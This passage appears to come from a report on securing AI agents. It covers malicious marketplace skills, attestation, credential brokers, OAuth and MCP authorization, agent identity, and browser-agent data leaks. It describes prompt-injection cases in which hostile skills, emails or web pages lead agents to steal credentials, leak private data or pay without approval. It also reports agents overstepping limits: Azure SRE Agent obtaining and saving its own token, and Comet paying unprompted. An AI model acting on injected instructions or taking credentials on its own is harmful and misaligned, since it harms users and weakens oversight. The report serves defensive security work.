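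One of the 314 skills posed as a source of financial data. No antivirus engine flagged the package, which contained almost no code. Its written set-up instructions led users to install malware from elsewhere. On a Mac, that malware collected passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Sixteen engines flagged the Mac program when VirusTotal submitted it separately, so the missing safeguard was a check on the instructions. VirusTotal now uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to read the whole package and summarize what the skill would actually do. VirusTotal's follow-up, *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), describes skills that alter what an agent does in later sessions, and deleting such a skill may not undo the change.

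ClawHub responded within days by adding VirusTotal's scans. Verma (2026) describes the procedure in *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps*. ClawHub hashes each uploaded skill and looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. VirusTotal scans any skill that is not already in the database. ClawHub then automatically approves skills that pass, attaches warnings to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of those labelled malicious. Underhill reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (2026) that OpenClaw said it submits complete packages so that the model can judge a skill's behaviour as well as match known malware. ClawHub also introduced a code scanner called ClawScan.

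Verma reported a much larger count in *Over 1,100 Malicious Skills Found on OpenClaw Marketplace* (20 February 2026) and wrote that the marketplace's most downloaded skill had been malware. This is a press account of other people's research, so it deserves less weight than the early February audits. A rising count would not by itself mean that the new checks had failed, because researchers were searching harder and the marketplace was growing.

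Unit 42 provides better evidence about the checks. Between February and May 2026, it found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two delivered malware that steals data from Macs. Both followed a pattern that researchers had documented in more than 300 skills in February, yet ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Another skill contained a file too large for many scanners to process. The security firm JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May with a clean verdict from VirusTotal. Scanners should fail any file they cannot process.

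The other two tried to make money from users. One steered financial advice towards products that paid its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency for the operator's profit. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen and document its skills. Unit 42 was looking for cases that had evaded detection, so its count of five is not an estimate of how many malicious skills remained.

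Unit 42 recommends that organizations verify the publisher of every skill and audit its files line by line. This is feasible for a company that uses ten skills but probably not for a marketplace, since Pirch and colleagues report over a million skills on offer across marketplaces.

Scanning on the user's own machine has a different weakness. In June 2026, VirusTotal (2026) described a plug-in for OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, that automatically uploads compiled programs for analysis but never scripts or text. This protects privacy but leaves out the part of a skill that contains its instructions. By default, the agent keeps working if VirusTotal is unreachable. Users can turn on blocking, but it covers only files whose exact hash VirusTotal has already flagged. Hashes work well for signatures because any change to a file changes its hash, but this also means an attacker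 can evade a blocklist by changing one character of a malicious file.

### The limits of a valid signature

A signature shows where a package came from and that nobody has altered it, but it is not evidence that the package behaves well. This limit matters more for skills than for ordinary programs, because a model interprets a skill's text and can act on it differently from one task to the next. Approving a signed skill therefore means approving its wording, not a fixed set of actions.

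Anthropic divides the danger of outside resources into harmful code and prompt injection. Pinning versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source code address harmful code but not prompt injection. The model can read an instruction to forward the user's mail whether or not the skill containing it is signed.

Remote connectors weaken even the protection against harmful code. A remote connector runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can change it after the user has approved it. The encrypted connection authenticates the domain but not the program running there. A runtime can hash the connector's tool descriptions and ask for approval again if they change, but this would not detect new behaviour if the descriptions stayed the same. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and recommends treating all others as untrusted. It suggests trying them first on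 fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm. Such a trial is worth doing, but the connector may behave differently later.

Anthropic considers local tools safer because a user can read the code, pin the version and know that it will not change. These protections don't cover data the tool loads while running. A commission-earning skill described by Unit 42 fetched a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's server each time an agent used it. The publisher could therefore change the agent's recommendations without changing the installed files or the skill's hash.

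Even a legitimate connector can deliver a hostile message. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a project's description file containing hidden instructions. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results before they enter the model's context, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks. Relying on logs afterwards would be worse, because a successful theft appears in them only as an authorized request. Provenance labels instead record that the text came from outside.

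### Verifying before loading

A component should be verified before it runs, because a malicious one that is already running could interfere with its own inspection. On a computer with secure boot, the firmware verifies the program that loads the operating system before running it, and that program verifies the kernel before starting it.

The three flaws that let a project's code run too early in Claude Code were failures of this kind. Claude Code acted on material from a folder before asking whether the user trusted that folder, and the fix for all three was to ask first. In the most direct case, a developer had copied a project to review someone else's proposed change, a common task that people do because they have not yet decided whether to trust the code.

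Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same computer as suspiciously as they would a request from the internet. An outsider may have written the content, even though all three feel local and therefore safe.

Even in the right place, a trust prompt is weaker than a signature check, because the user's click doesn't show who wrote the settings or whether anyone has changed them. The approval may also cover files added to the folder later, unless the runtime stores a hash of the approved settings and asks again when they change. For skills, VirusTotal recommends that users treat the skill folder as trusted code and strictly control who can modify it.

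### What attestation can prove

A signature check happens on the computer that will run the program, so it doesn't show someone elsewhere what that computer is running. Attestation provides that evidence. *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes it as cryptographic proof, for any outside party, that only trusted software, drivers and boot processes are running on an AWS virtual server.

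Attestation begins with measurement. In the usual scheme, the machine hashes each component c before it runs and adds the result to a protected register R:

R ← H(R ‖ H(c))

The symbol ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final number depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. The system's owner builds a known good version in advance and records the values it produces, which AWS calls reference measurements. According to AWS, Nitro Enclaves, an older AWS product for isolated computing, has six measurements, including a hash of the whole image file.

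When the machine later needs a secret, trusted hardware or the hypervisor signs a document containing the current measurements. The service that holds the secret verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the reference values. For Nitro Enclaves and NitroTPM, which provides attestation for ordinary AWS servers, the AWS documentation says that its key service also encrypts the reply with a public key from the attestation document. Anyone who intercepts the reply therefore cannot read it without the matching private key.

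In November 2026, AWS extended attestation to much smaller units with Nitro Sandboxes, which it listed in its weekly roundup of 16 November. According to its compute blog, each container gets the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine, with "zero operator access, and cryptographic attestation". *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) includes AI agents that run code they have generated among the intended uses. Isolated mode protects the host and neighbouring workloads from whatever runs inside the sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the workload from the host's administrators and supports attestation before the release of secrets.

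Vaughan-Nichols argues that customers can trust the feature because the underlying Nitro system has been in use since 2017. That is a good reason to trust the hypervisor, but a weaker reason to trust the new software that creates and manages the sandboxes. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), the sandboxes have no direct access to graphics processors, are limited to five per virtual processor, and get half the computing power on servers whose processor cores each run two threads. AWS does not charge extra for the sandboxes themselves.

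A company could use attestation to protect the catering assistant's mailbox credential. Its key service would release the credential only to the exact version of the runtime that sends every action through a checkpoint. If someone removed the checkpoint, the measurements would change and the runtime would not get the credential. The company would still have to trust AWS, which supplies the hardware and signs the evidence. It would also have to trust the approved software, because software approved with a flaw would still produce the expected measurements.

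Measurements taken at start-up don't cover code that is added or changed later. OpenClaw can install skills and modify its own code while running, so its start-up measurements may soon be out of date. If the runtime calls a model on another company's servers, attestation of the runtime's machine doesn't show which model produced the response.

Measuring the model as well, with a hash of its parameters, would identify it but not establish what it will do. Two assistants with identical measurements can act differently if one has read a hostile message. Anthropic's phishing exercise did not depend on altered software, so attestation would have confirmed that Claude Code was genuine while it sent the employee's credentials away.

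## Credentials, permissions and agent identity

An agent that runs under its user's account inherits all of the user's permissions. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code could send away an employee's cloud credentials because it ran under the employee's account, which could read the file containing them. The services an agent contacts also cannot distinguish it from its user. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of a hostile web page that tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at two in the morning. Because the agent uses the employee's token, the logs show a normal export by the employee, with no sign that a program ran it unattended.

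Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* that when several agents share a credential, services have trouble determining which agent made a request, and the credential can give an agent more access than its task requires. Revoking the credential to stop one agent also cuts off the others that use it.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, originally ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an injected instruction therefore only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the tokens. An attacker who obtained them could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work. Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic did not want to rely on them because that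 assumes a capable model can't do much with a limited token.

The service now keeps connector credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls a connector, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies only the session. The proxy fetches the credential from the vault and makes the call, so the credential never reaches the sandbox or the agent loop. Software that holds credentials and uses them on behalf of other programs is called a credential broker.

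On a personal computer, Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine gets a token that has reduced permissions and lasts for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own credentials.

In August 2026, Microsoft described a stricter broker for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired, and the agent obtained a new one by itself and saved it for reuse. Nothing separated the agent from the software that was supposed to issue its credentials. Microsoft has since moved the agent's tools and code into a microVM, and a service outside the microVM now controls the credentials.

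Ordinary tools such as Git still request a credential, but they receive a handle that is useless by itself. Each handle is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A proxy outside the microVM checks these conditions before replacing the handle with a short-lived credential. A handle for one code repository does not work for another, even if both are on github.com. A domain allowlist can't distinguish between the two repositories, and an agent often needs to reach the same services where a stolen credential would be useful.

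Some credentials never need to leave the host. Docker can connect its sandboxes to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the private keys for remote logins. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures from it but cannot copy the keys. While the sandbox is connected to the SSH agent, a hijacked AI agent could still log in to any server that accepts those keys and that the network rules allow.

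Brokers do not protect secrets that reach the agent as ordinary data. Azure SRE Agent once found a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report and stored it in its long-term memory, next to a reminder that the credential was off limits. This left copies in two places that nobody would think to check when replacing the credential. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them, but it can remove only those it recognizes.

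### One email request

Suppose the catering assistant finds a difference between the invoice and the order, and the user asks it to email the caterer. In a design that combines Anthropic's vault with Microsoft's checks on each call, the request takes five steps:

1. The model outputs a request to send an email, with a recipient, a subject and a text. The request contains no password or token, because the model has never received one.
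2. The runtime checks that this session may use the mail tool and passes the call to the proxy with the session token.
3. The proxy checks that the session token is still valid and that the call is for a permitted operation. It then fetches the user's mail token from the vault.
4. The proxy adds the mail token to the request and sends it to the mail provider over an encrypted connection.
5. The provider checks the token, sends the message from the user's address and returns a result. The proxy passes the result to the runtime without the token.

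If the invoice contained an injected instruction, the hijacked agent could not give the attacker the mail token. The attacker could not log in from another computer, and the agent's access would stop as soon as someone revoked the session token.

Until then, the agent could do anything the session permits, including searching the mailbox and sending what it found to any address in the user's name. Single-use handles would not prevent this, because the runtime would issue a valid handle for the injected call too. Microsoft acknowledges that its broker does not stop an authorized action from being wrong. Mailbox access is especially dangerous because other sites send password-reset links there, each of which works as a credential for another account.

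### Delegated access with OAuth

The mail token usually comes from OAuth, a four-party protocol that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. OAuth is nearly two decades old, and most people have used it, for example to let an application see their calendar (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

| Party in OAuth | What it does | In the catering task |
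|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Grants access | The user |
| Client | Requests access and uses it | The agent runtime |
| Authorization server | Logs the user in, asks for consent and issues tokens | The mail provider's login service |
| Resource server | Holds the data and checks tokens | The mail provider's mailbox service |

The client first creates a random value v. It sends the user's browser to the authorization server with the hash H(v) and a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. The user logs in on that server, so the client never receives the password. A consent screen lists the requested scopes, and if the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.

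The client then submits the code together with v. The server hashes v and, if the result matches the hash it received earlier, issues an access token. A program that had intercepted the code could not use it without v. Access tokens often last only about an hour, but the server may also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens. Services generally accept an access token from whoever presents it, so a thief can use a stolen one. A stolen refresh token is worse because the thief can keep exchanging it for new access tokens, so keeping the refresh token in the vault matters most.

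### The MCP authorization rules

The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth 2.1 to control access to protected connectors. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the connector acts as the resource server and the agent's host application as the client. The authentication rules have changed often, and Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older connectors may not have kept up.

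The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, requires each connector to publish a description of itself that identifies the authorization server clients should use. Each access token is short-lived and valid for only one connector. If the mail connector checks which connector a token was meant for, the operator of a malicious weather connector cannot use the token it receives to read the user's mail through the mail connector.

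The revision also changes how a client identifies itself. MCP's maintainers have deprecated the method that let a client register automatically with an authorization server it had never dealt with, although servers may still offer it for older software. Clients should now use a web address as their identifier, and the authorization server reads a description of the client at that address. Like the MCP Registry's check on publishers, this method shows who controls a domain but not whether they are honest.

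One runtime may use many connectors that belong to different organizations and rely on different authorization servers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July changes make a server less likely to accept authorization data that originated elsewhere. These changes protect the token, but an injected instruction can still make the model misuse a connector that the user has properly authorized.

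Employees who connect an agent to a dozen services may have to approve each one separately. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension, stable since June 2026, that lets a company grant this access centrally through its identity provider, the service where employees log in. Employees then have their connectors from the first login. Adopters include Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta. The extension gives administrators more control but may weaken least privilege, because an agent can start with access to every connector its user might need, including many the task doesn't require.

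### Where scopes are too coarse

An AI catering assistant needs to read only one email thread to check an invoice. Gmail's scopes separate reading from sending, but permission to read the text of messages covers the whole mailbox, so the user has to share all of it or do without the assistant. Cloud permissions can also be broad. According to Microsoft, administrators of Azure SRE Agent cannot remove individual permissions, only the agent's access to an entire resource group, which is a set of cloud resources managed together.

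Scopes also specify which operations an agent may perform, but not for what purpose. Permission to send mail allows an agent to email a question to a caterer or the user's tax records to a stranger. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists what agent authorization may need, starting with the agent's mission, meaning what it is trying to do, for whom and within what limits. A consent screen collects none of this, and the user grants consent only once, while the agent's tasks change from day to day.

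Every request passes through the broker, so it can enforce limits that the service does not offer. For the catering task, it could return only messages from the caterer's address and send mail only to that address. Microsoft's handles impose this kind of limit on repositories. However, someone has to write and maintain rules for each service, and a rule that is too strict will block legitimate work.

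Giving the agent a separate account is a simpler solution. 1Password describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and became alarmed at how much it could reach. The customer then moved it to a dedicated computer with its own email address and password manager account, as though it were a new employee. If the catering assistant had its own mailbox and the user forwarded the caterer's messages to it, the assistant could have permission to read the whole mailbox and would see only those messages.

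### Extension of the user or separate principal

The new-employee arrangement makes the agent a principal, a person or program with its own identity and permissions in a system. The alternative is to treat the agent as an extension of its user. Anthropic regards the choice as unsettled and expects a blend of the two.

Acting with the user's own identity and permissions is natural for a personal assistant, because its job is to work with that user's mail and calendar. Nobody has to set up new permissions for it, it can't do anything the user isn't allowed to do, and it loses access when the user does. But it normally has far more access than any one task needs, and its mistakes appear in the logs as the user's actions.

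A separate identity for each agent lets a company trace what the agent did, limit it to its own job and revoke its access without affecting anyone else. It also suits agents that respond to alarms at night, when no employee is logged in. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, includes traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

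Creating a separate identity for every agent could take a lot of administration. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft by engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity, proposes a way to avoid most of it. The platform that hosts the agents runs an identity provider, which signs a short-lived statement naming one agent. The agent presents this statement to a service's authorization server, which checks the signature and then applies its own policy to decide what access to give. An administrator configures the server once to trust the platform, so it can accept new agents without separate setup. The platform never reassigns an agent's identifier, so a new agent cannot inherit the permissions of a deleted one.

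The draft dates from 2 November 2026 and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards, but companies have begun using it. Pogorelec reported in December that Anthropic supported it in test versions of two products and that the software companies Datadog and PostHog accepted it in their connectors. CVS Health uses it so that teams can build agents without an administrator setting up access for each one. This requires trusting the platform, because an attacker who obtained its signing key could impersonate any of its agents.

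Giving an agent its own identity creates a new risk when people with different permissions share the agent. Suppose an agent is allowed to restart servers but a junior employee is not. If the agent uses its own authority to restart a server at the employee's request, it is a confused deputy. Microsoft's rule for Azure SRE Agent is that the surrounding software may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. People with the reader role can watch the agent but not direct it, users can chat with it, operators can manage shared settings, and administrators can approve highly privileged actions. The caller's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts to reason.

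The draft leaves acting on behalf of a user to other mechanisms. One is OAuth token exchange, a standard published in January 2020. Darinor explains that it can put two identities in one token, a field called *sub* for the person who delegated the task and one called *act* for the agent performing it. A service could then record both in its log. It could also check both sets of permissions. If U is what the user may do, A is what the agent may do and S is what the granted scopes allow, the service would permit only

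U ∩ A ∩ S

that is, the actions in all three sets. The junior employee could not use the agent to restart a server, and the agent could not use an administrator's full access for a minor task. The token does not produce this result by itself, since each service has to perform the check. Darinor writes that most agent stacks still impersonate the user.

Azure SRE Agent instead switches between the two identities. Each agent has its own identity in Azure, and Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels of access, one for reading and one that also allows changes. The agent uses its own identity when that has sufficient permissions. Otherwise it asks to use a person's permissions temporarily, and only someone with the agent's administrator role can approve this. Trying the agent's identity first is practical for unattended work, but most requests to Azure then carry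 only that identity. Microsoft's role checks therefore have to prevent a user with limited permissions from using the agent's authority.

Developers can also choose whose authority to use separately for each connector. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a design in which one database query runs with the employee's authority, while the agent uses its own identity for Google's BigQuery data warehouse. A backend service sends email after someone approves it.

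*OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal OpenClaw agents have full access to codebases, and that one of them can trace a reported fault, write a fix and merge it. In November 2026, OpenAI said it secures such agents by combining agent identity with sandboxing, automatic review, monitoring, and trusted services that manage the agents from outside. Identity can help OpenAI find out which agent made a change and shut that agent off, but an agent with full access to the code needs the other protections to keep it from making a harmful change.

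A token that names both the user and the agent seems the best fit for a personal assistant, and a separate identity for an agent that works unattended. The case for both rests on design arguments and a few incidents, not on measurements of how much harm they prevent. Common standards are still some way off. Flanagan describes two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth, and a broader effort at the IETF. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity as a priority for future releases of the protocol. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on agent identity and authorization, and Anthropic recommends it to developers for questions that containment does not address.

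### Verifying who is giving the instructions

An agent also has to know who is talking to it. In OpenClaw, this is the gateway's job.

Pairing is one way to admit a new sender. When a stranger messages the agent, the gateway replies with a short code and ignores the stranger's messages until the owner approves that code. The owner can also list permitted accounts in advance. Both methods verify the account, not the person using it, so someone who takes over the owner's chat account can give the agent orders. An email's sender address is weaker evidence, because an attacker can forge it unless the receiving mail service checks where the message came from.

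Approved senders do not all need the same powers. OpenClaw's gateway can route different contacts to different agents, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. An agent with calendar access can answer the owner's private messages, while another with access only to product documents answers a support channel. This is safer than relying on one agent to remember what each person may request. Anthropic's Claude Tag lets administrators choose which Slack channels can connect to a service. Access then depends partly on who can post in the channel, so adding someone to it may give that person some influence over an agent.

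Sender checks apply only to people who address the agent directly. The caterer can put text in front of the assistant without pairing with it, because the assistant reads the caterer's email through its mail tool. A verified sender can also pass on someone else's words, as the employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise did. After that exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack. They were legitimate colleagues discussing the prompt, not instructing an agent, but someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Anthropic's team added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

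### Passing authority to sub-agents

Many agents delegate parts of a task to sub-agents. Under least privilege, a sub-agent should receive only what its part requires, and never more than its parent has:

P(sub-agent) ⊆ P(parent)

A sub-agent that extracts the total from a caterer's emailed invoice needs to read only that email and does not need permission to send mail. In practice, sub-agents often receive all of their parent agent's permissions, as Li and colleagues found with file access in three coding agents.

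OAuth token exchange can record a chain of delegation by nesting one *act* field inside another. But under the standard, services must treat earlier agents in the chain as information only and base access decisions on the current one. If a restricted agent passes a task to a more powerful one, a service that follows the standard will ignore the first agent's restrictions. The authorization server therefore has to reduce the permissions each time it issues a token for the next agent. This matters more in Managed Agents, because its agents can pass sandboxes and tools to one another.

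A sub-agent can protect its parent agent by reading untrusted material and returning only structured facts. Anthropic warns that this backfires if the parent trusts the reply more than a raw tool result because it came from another agent in the same system. If a malicious email has misled the sub-agent, such a parent would trust the attacker's claim more than if it had read the email itself.

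## Access to browsers and email

A credential broker can keep the user's mail token away from the model, but an agent that works in the user's own browser doesn't need the token. The user is already logged in, and the browser adds the session's cookies (data that identifies a logged-in user) to every request the agent makes. If a hostile email persuades the catering assistant to confirm a larger order, the assistant opens the caterer's site and clicks a button. No program has accessed a forbidden file or contacted an unlisted domain, and the caterer's server receives the same request as if the user had clicked.

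A sandbox around code does little to stop a harmful click, because the click breaks none of the sandbox's rules. Goel similarly concludes that sandboxing a cloud agent reduces the authority it inherits but cannot by itself prevent prompt injection. The runtime also has little to check when an agent uses a browser. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mail tool can have separate functions for sending and deleting, whereas a click can do either, depending on what is under the pointer. An agent in a logged-in browser has the whole lethal trifecta even if it can only view pages and click.

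Some products add few checks. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a test of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Researchers sent Comet to a counterfeit Walmart shop to order a watch, and it sometimes paid with the user's stored card without asking first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that Comet lacked the approval steps that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has for sensitive operations. It also found no published safety tests of Comet as an agent.

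### The same-origin policy

A browser holds pages from many sites at once, and most of them run code. The same-origin policy stops a script on one site's page from reading another site's data. Without it, any page the user opened could read the user's bank balance from another tab. The origin of a page w has three parts,

o(w) = (scheme, host, port)

where the scheme is the protocol, such as http or https, the host is the full domain name, and the port is the number of the network service. A script on page w₂ may read data belonging to page w₁ only if o(w₁) = o(w₂). All three parts must match, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of one page have different origins.

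The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a user from copying an address from one tab and pasting it into another. The user has chosen to move that text, whereas an agent does so automatically when it reads one site, keeps the text in its context and types it into another site. The browser permits both steps. The catering assistant needs them because it may have to type an invoice number from the mailbox into the caterer's search box. If it types the text of some other email there, it leaks private data, but the browser has no rule that distinguishes the two cases.

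In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined the agents in seven browsers for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. On ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, they demonstrated a complete attack in which one test site stole data from another. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack, so only the model's resistance to prompt injection could prevent it. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer because their agents received limited information about a page and could do less with it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner especially caution against Claude for Chrome, an extension that could run its own code inside pages.

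Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often such leaks happen. They built imitations of ten kinds of private website, such as banking and email, and five kinds where other people can read what the agent writes, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent did a legitimate task on a private site and then another on a public site that contained a planted instruction. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Their results for Atlas with GPT-5.5 add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. The agent leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, probably because the attacker controlled the whole page there, and in 12 of 30 runs on GitHub, where the attacker could only post text.

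The open-source browser BrowserOS leaked private data in one setup even without an attacker. When a page displayed a private site inside a frame (a window onto another site) and the user asked for a written summary of the page, BrowserOS copied the private data into the page every time. It never did so when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection.

These rates are better evidence of what is possible than of what happens in ordinary use, because the private data was always fresh in the agent's context and the researchers tested each combination of sites only three times in the commercial browsers.

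The proposed remedy, SOPGuard, records the origin of everything the agent reads and asks the user before the agent types text from one origin into another. Adding it to BrowserOS cut the leak rate on the same benchmark to zero. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, with no significant change in how many the agent completed. SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to identify which sites new text came from, so its labels are less dependable than the browser's own. Formal data-flow rules are meant to avoid that dependence on the model. SOPGuard also relies on the user's answers. The catering task requires transfers between sites, and a user who has approved a dozen harmless transfers may approve a harmful one.

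Scanning pages for injected text was a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors, and none had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site.

### Google's design for agents in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), published by Google in December 2025, describes a design that extends the idea of origins to agents. A planning model reads pages and proposes actions, and is surrounded by checks that web content cannot reach directly.

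For each task, a gating function picks the relevant origins and puts each in a read-only or a read-writable set. The agent may read pages from both sets, but it may click and type only on those from read-writable origins. In the catering task, the webmail site could be read-only and the caterer's site read-writable. A hostile email could not then make the agent send mail, because the agent would have no permission to click anything in the mailbox. If a page contains a frame from an origin in neither set, such as an advertisement, Chrome does not pass the frame's content to the model.

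Chrome's agent can request access to a new origin, but a separate check first determines whether that origin is relevant to the task. Chrome also restricts the URLs the model can generate to known, public ones, because a URL can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

The read-only and read-writable sets limit which sites can receive leaked data, but not what those sites receive. An agent allowed to read the mailbox and type on the caterer's site could still paste private mail into the caterer's order form. Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so an agent that needed to read the mailbox also had permission to act in it. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) confirmed in August that Chrome restricts agents to origins relevant to the task, but did not mention a separate read-only set.

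Google's second check is another Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews every action the planner proposes. It receives a description of the action and the user's goal, but no unfiltered web content, so a web page cannot give it instructions directly. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic rejects it and prompts the planner to try again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

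The critic should be good at stopping actions unrelated to the task, such as opening the bank's site while checking an invoice. It is probably worse at stopping a harmful action that resembles the requested one. If the user asks the agent to pay the caterer and a false invoice changes the amount, the critic has little to compare that amount with.

Chrome also asks the user before certain steps. It asks before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. It also asks before the agent signs in with Google's password manager, which never shows the model a password. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent tries to pause for permission, but Chrome relies partly on a model to recognise these steps, and the model can miss one. By August 2026, according to Berschadski, Chrome's automatic browsing stopped before it finalised a contract,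 submitted a financial transaction or sent a mass email. Chrome's history also marked the pages that the agent had opened in the background, which helps the user reconstruct what happened.

Parker reports that Google continually measures how often automated attacks succeed against Chrome, but gives no figures. Outside research has found one gap that better models would not close. Chrome hides irrelevant frames, but third parties can also add content without frames, through scripts that the site has loaded. A browser treats everything such a script writes as the site's own, so an advertisement inserted this way would pass Chrome's check. Iqbal found that this rule misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site across 1,270 real pages.

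Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script created each element. It then shows the model one element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can influence only what the agent does with that advertisement. Software rejects any action that the element doesn't support, such as clicking a plain heading, and asks for the user's consent before the agent acts on third-party content. Iqbal planted attacks on 1,091 real pages. The attacks got past INTACT's planner 12.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner, and those that got through still needed the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks and made the agent slower.

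INTACT trusts whatever the site's own servers deliver, which would normally include an email shown by a webmail service. INTACT would still keep the email's text out of decisions about other elements, but would not label the text as coming from an outsider.

### Separate profiles and logged-out modes

Users can get some of the same protection by giving the agent fewer logins. A browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and history, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate one for Claude without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. If the catering user logs in only at the caterer's site in that profile, no email or web page, however persuasive, can make the agent use the user's bank session, because the profile doesn't have one.

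The user has to set up the profile and log in again, and some tasks need an account that the user wanted to keep out of it. For example, the catering assistant needs an invoice from the user's mailbox. Logging in to the mailbox would expose all the user's mail, including password-reset links, so it would be safer for the user to save the invoice and give it to the assistant as a file.

Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's account credentials, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends this mode whenever a task doesn't require a login, and otherwise suggests limiting the agent to specific logged-in sites. A logged-out agent can compare caterers' prices but can't check an existing order. The mode also doesn't protect anything the user has told the agent. Atlas's Watch Mode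 keeps the user's attention on the agent while it works on sensitive sites, without removing any of its access.

The case for these modes rests on reasoning rather than measurement. An agent can't misuse a session it doesn't have, but nobody knows how many users accept the inconvenience.

Companies can restrict Claude in Chrome to a list of approved sites. Users can also let the password manager 1Password fill in logins, so that passwords and one-time codes never enter Claude's context. However, Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and anything visible in a screenshot becomes part of the conversation.

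### Limiting actions within a site

A profile or an origin set treats each site as a unit. The catering assistant requires finer control because it needs to view an order on the caterer's site but not place one. Blocking particular clicks would not provide that control, because an agent may find another route. When Meng and colleagues prevented an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it reached the site through a search engine.

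The ceLLMate system checks the requests that an agent's clicks produce. Placing an order on Amazon, for example, sends a particular kind of request to a particular address, whatever the page looks like. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", a file that matches these requests to named actions such as ViewCart and PlaceOrder. The site or another trusted party also writes policies that allow an action, deny it or attach a condition to it.

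When the user assigns a task, a language model selects the smallest set of policies that covers it. This model receives only the task and the policy descriptions, so web pages cannot influence its choice. The user reviews the selection, and a Chrome extension then checks every request. For "buy a coffee maker on Amazon for under $50", the policy would allow one order of up to $50. Without the limit of one order, a hijacked agent could place two orders of $49.

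Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's enforcement by assuming that the attacker had taken over the agent completely. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing code, with goals that included deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's login key. ceLLMate blocked all 12 under a policy that allowed the agent only to read and write GitLab issues. It increased the time for a series of 11 page visits from 13.93 seconds to between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds (7.25% to 15%), depending on the length of the sitemap. This added delay is much shorter than the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

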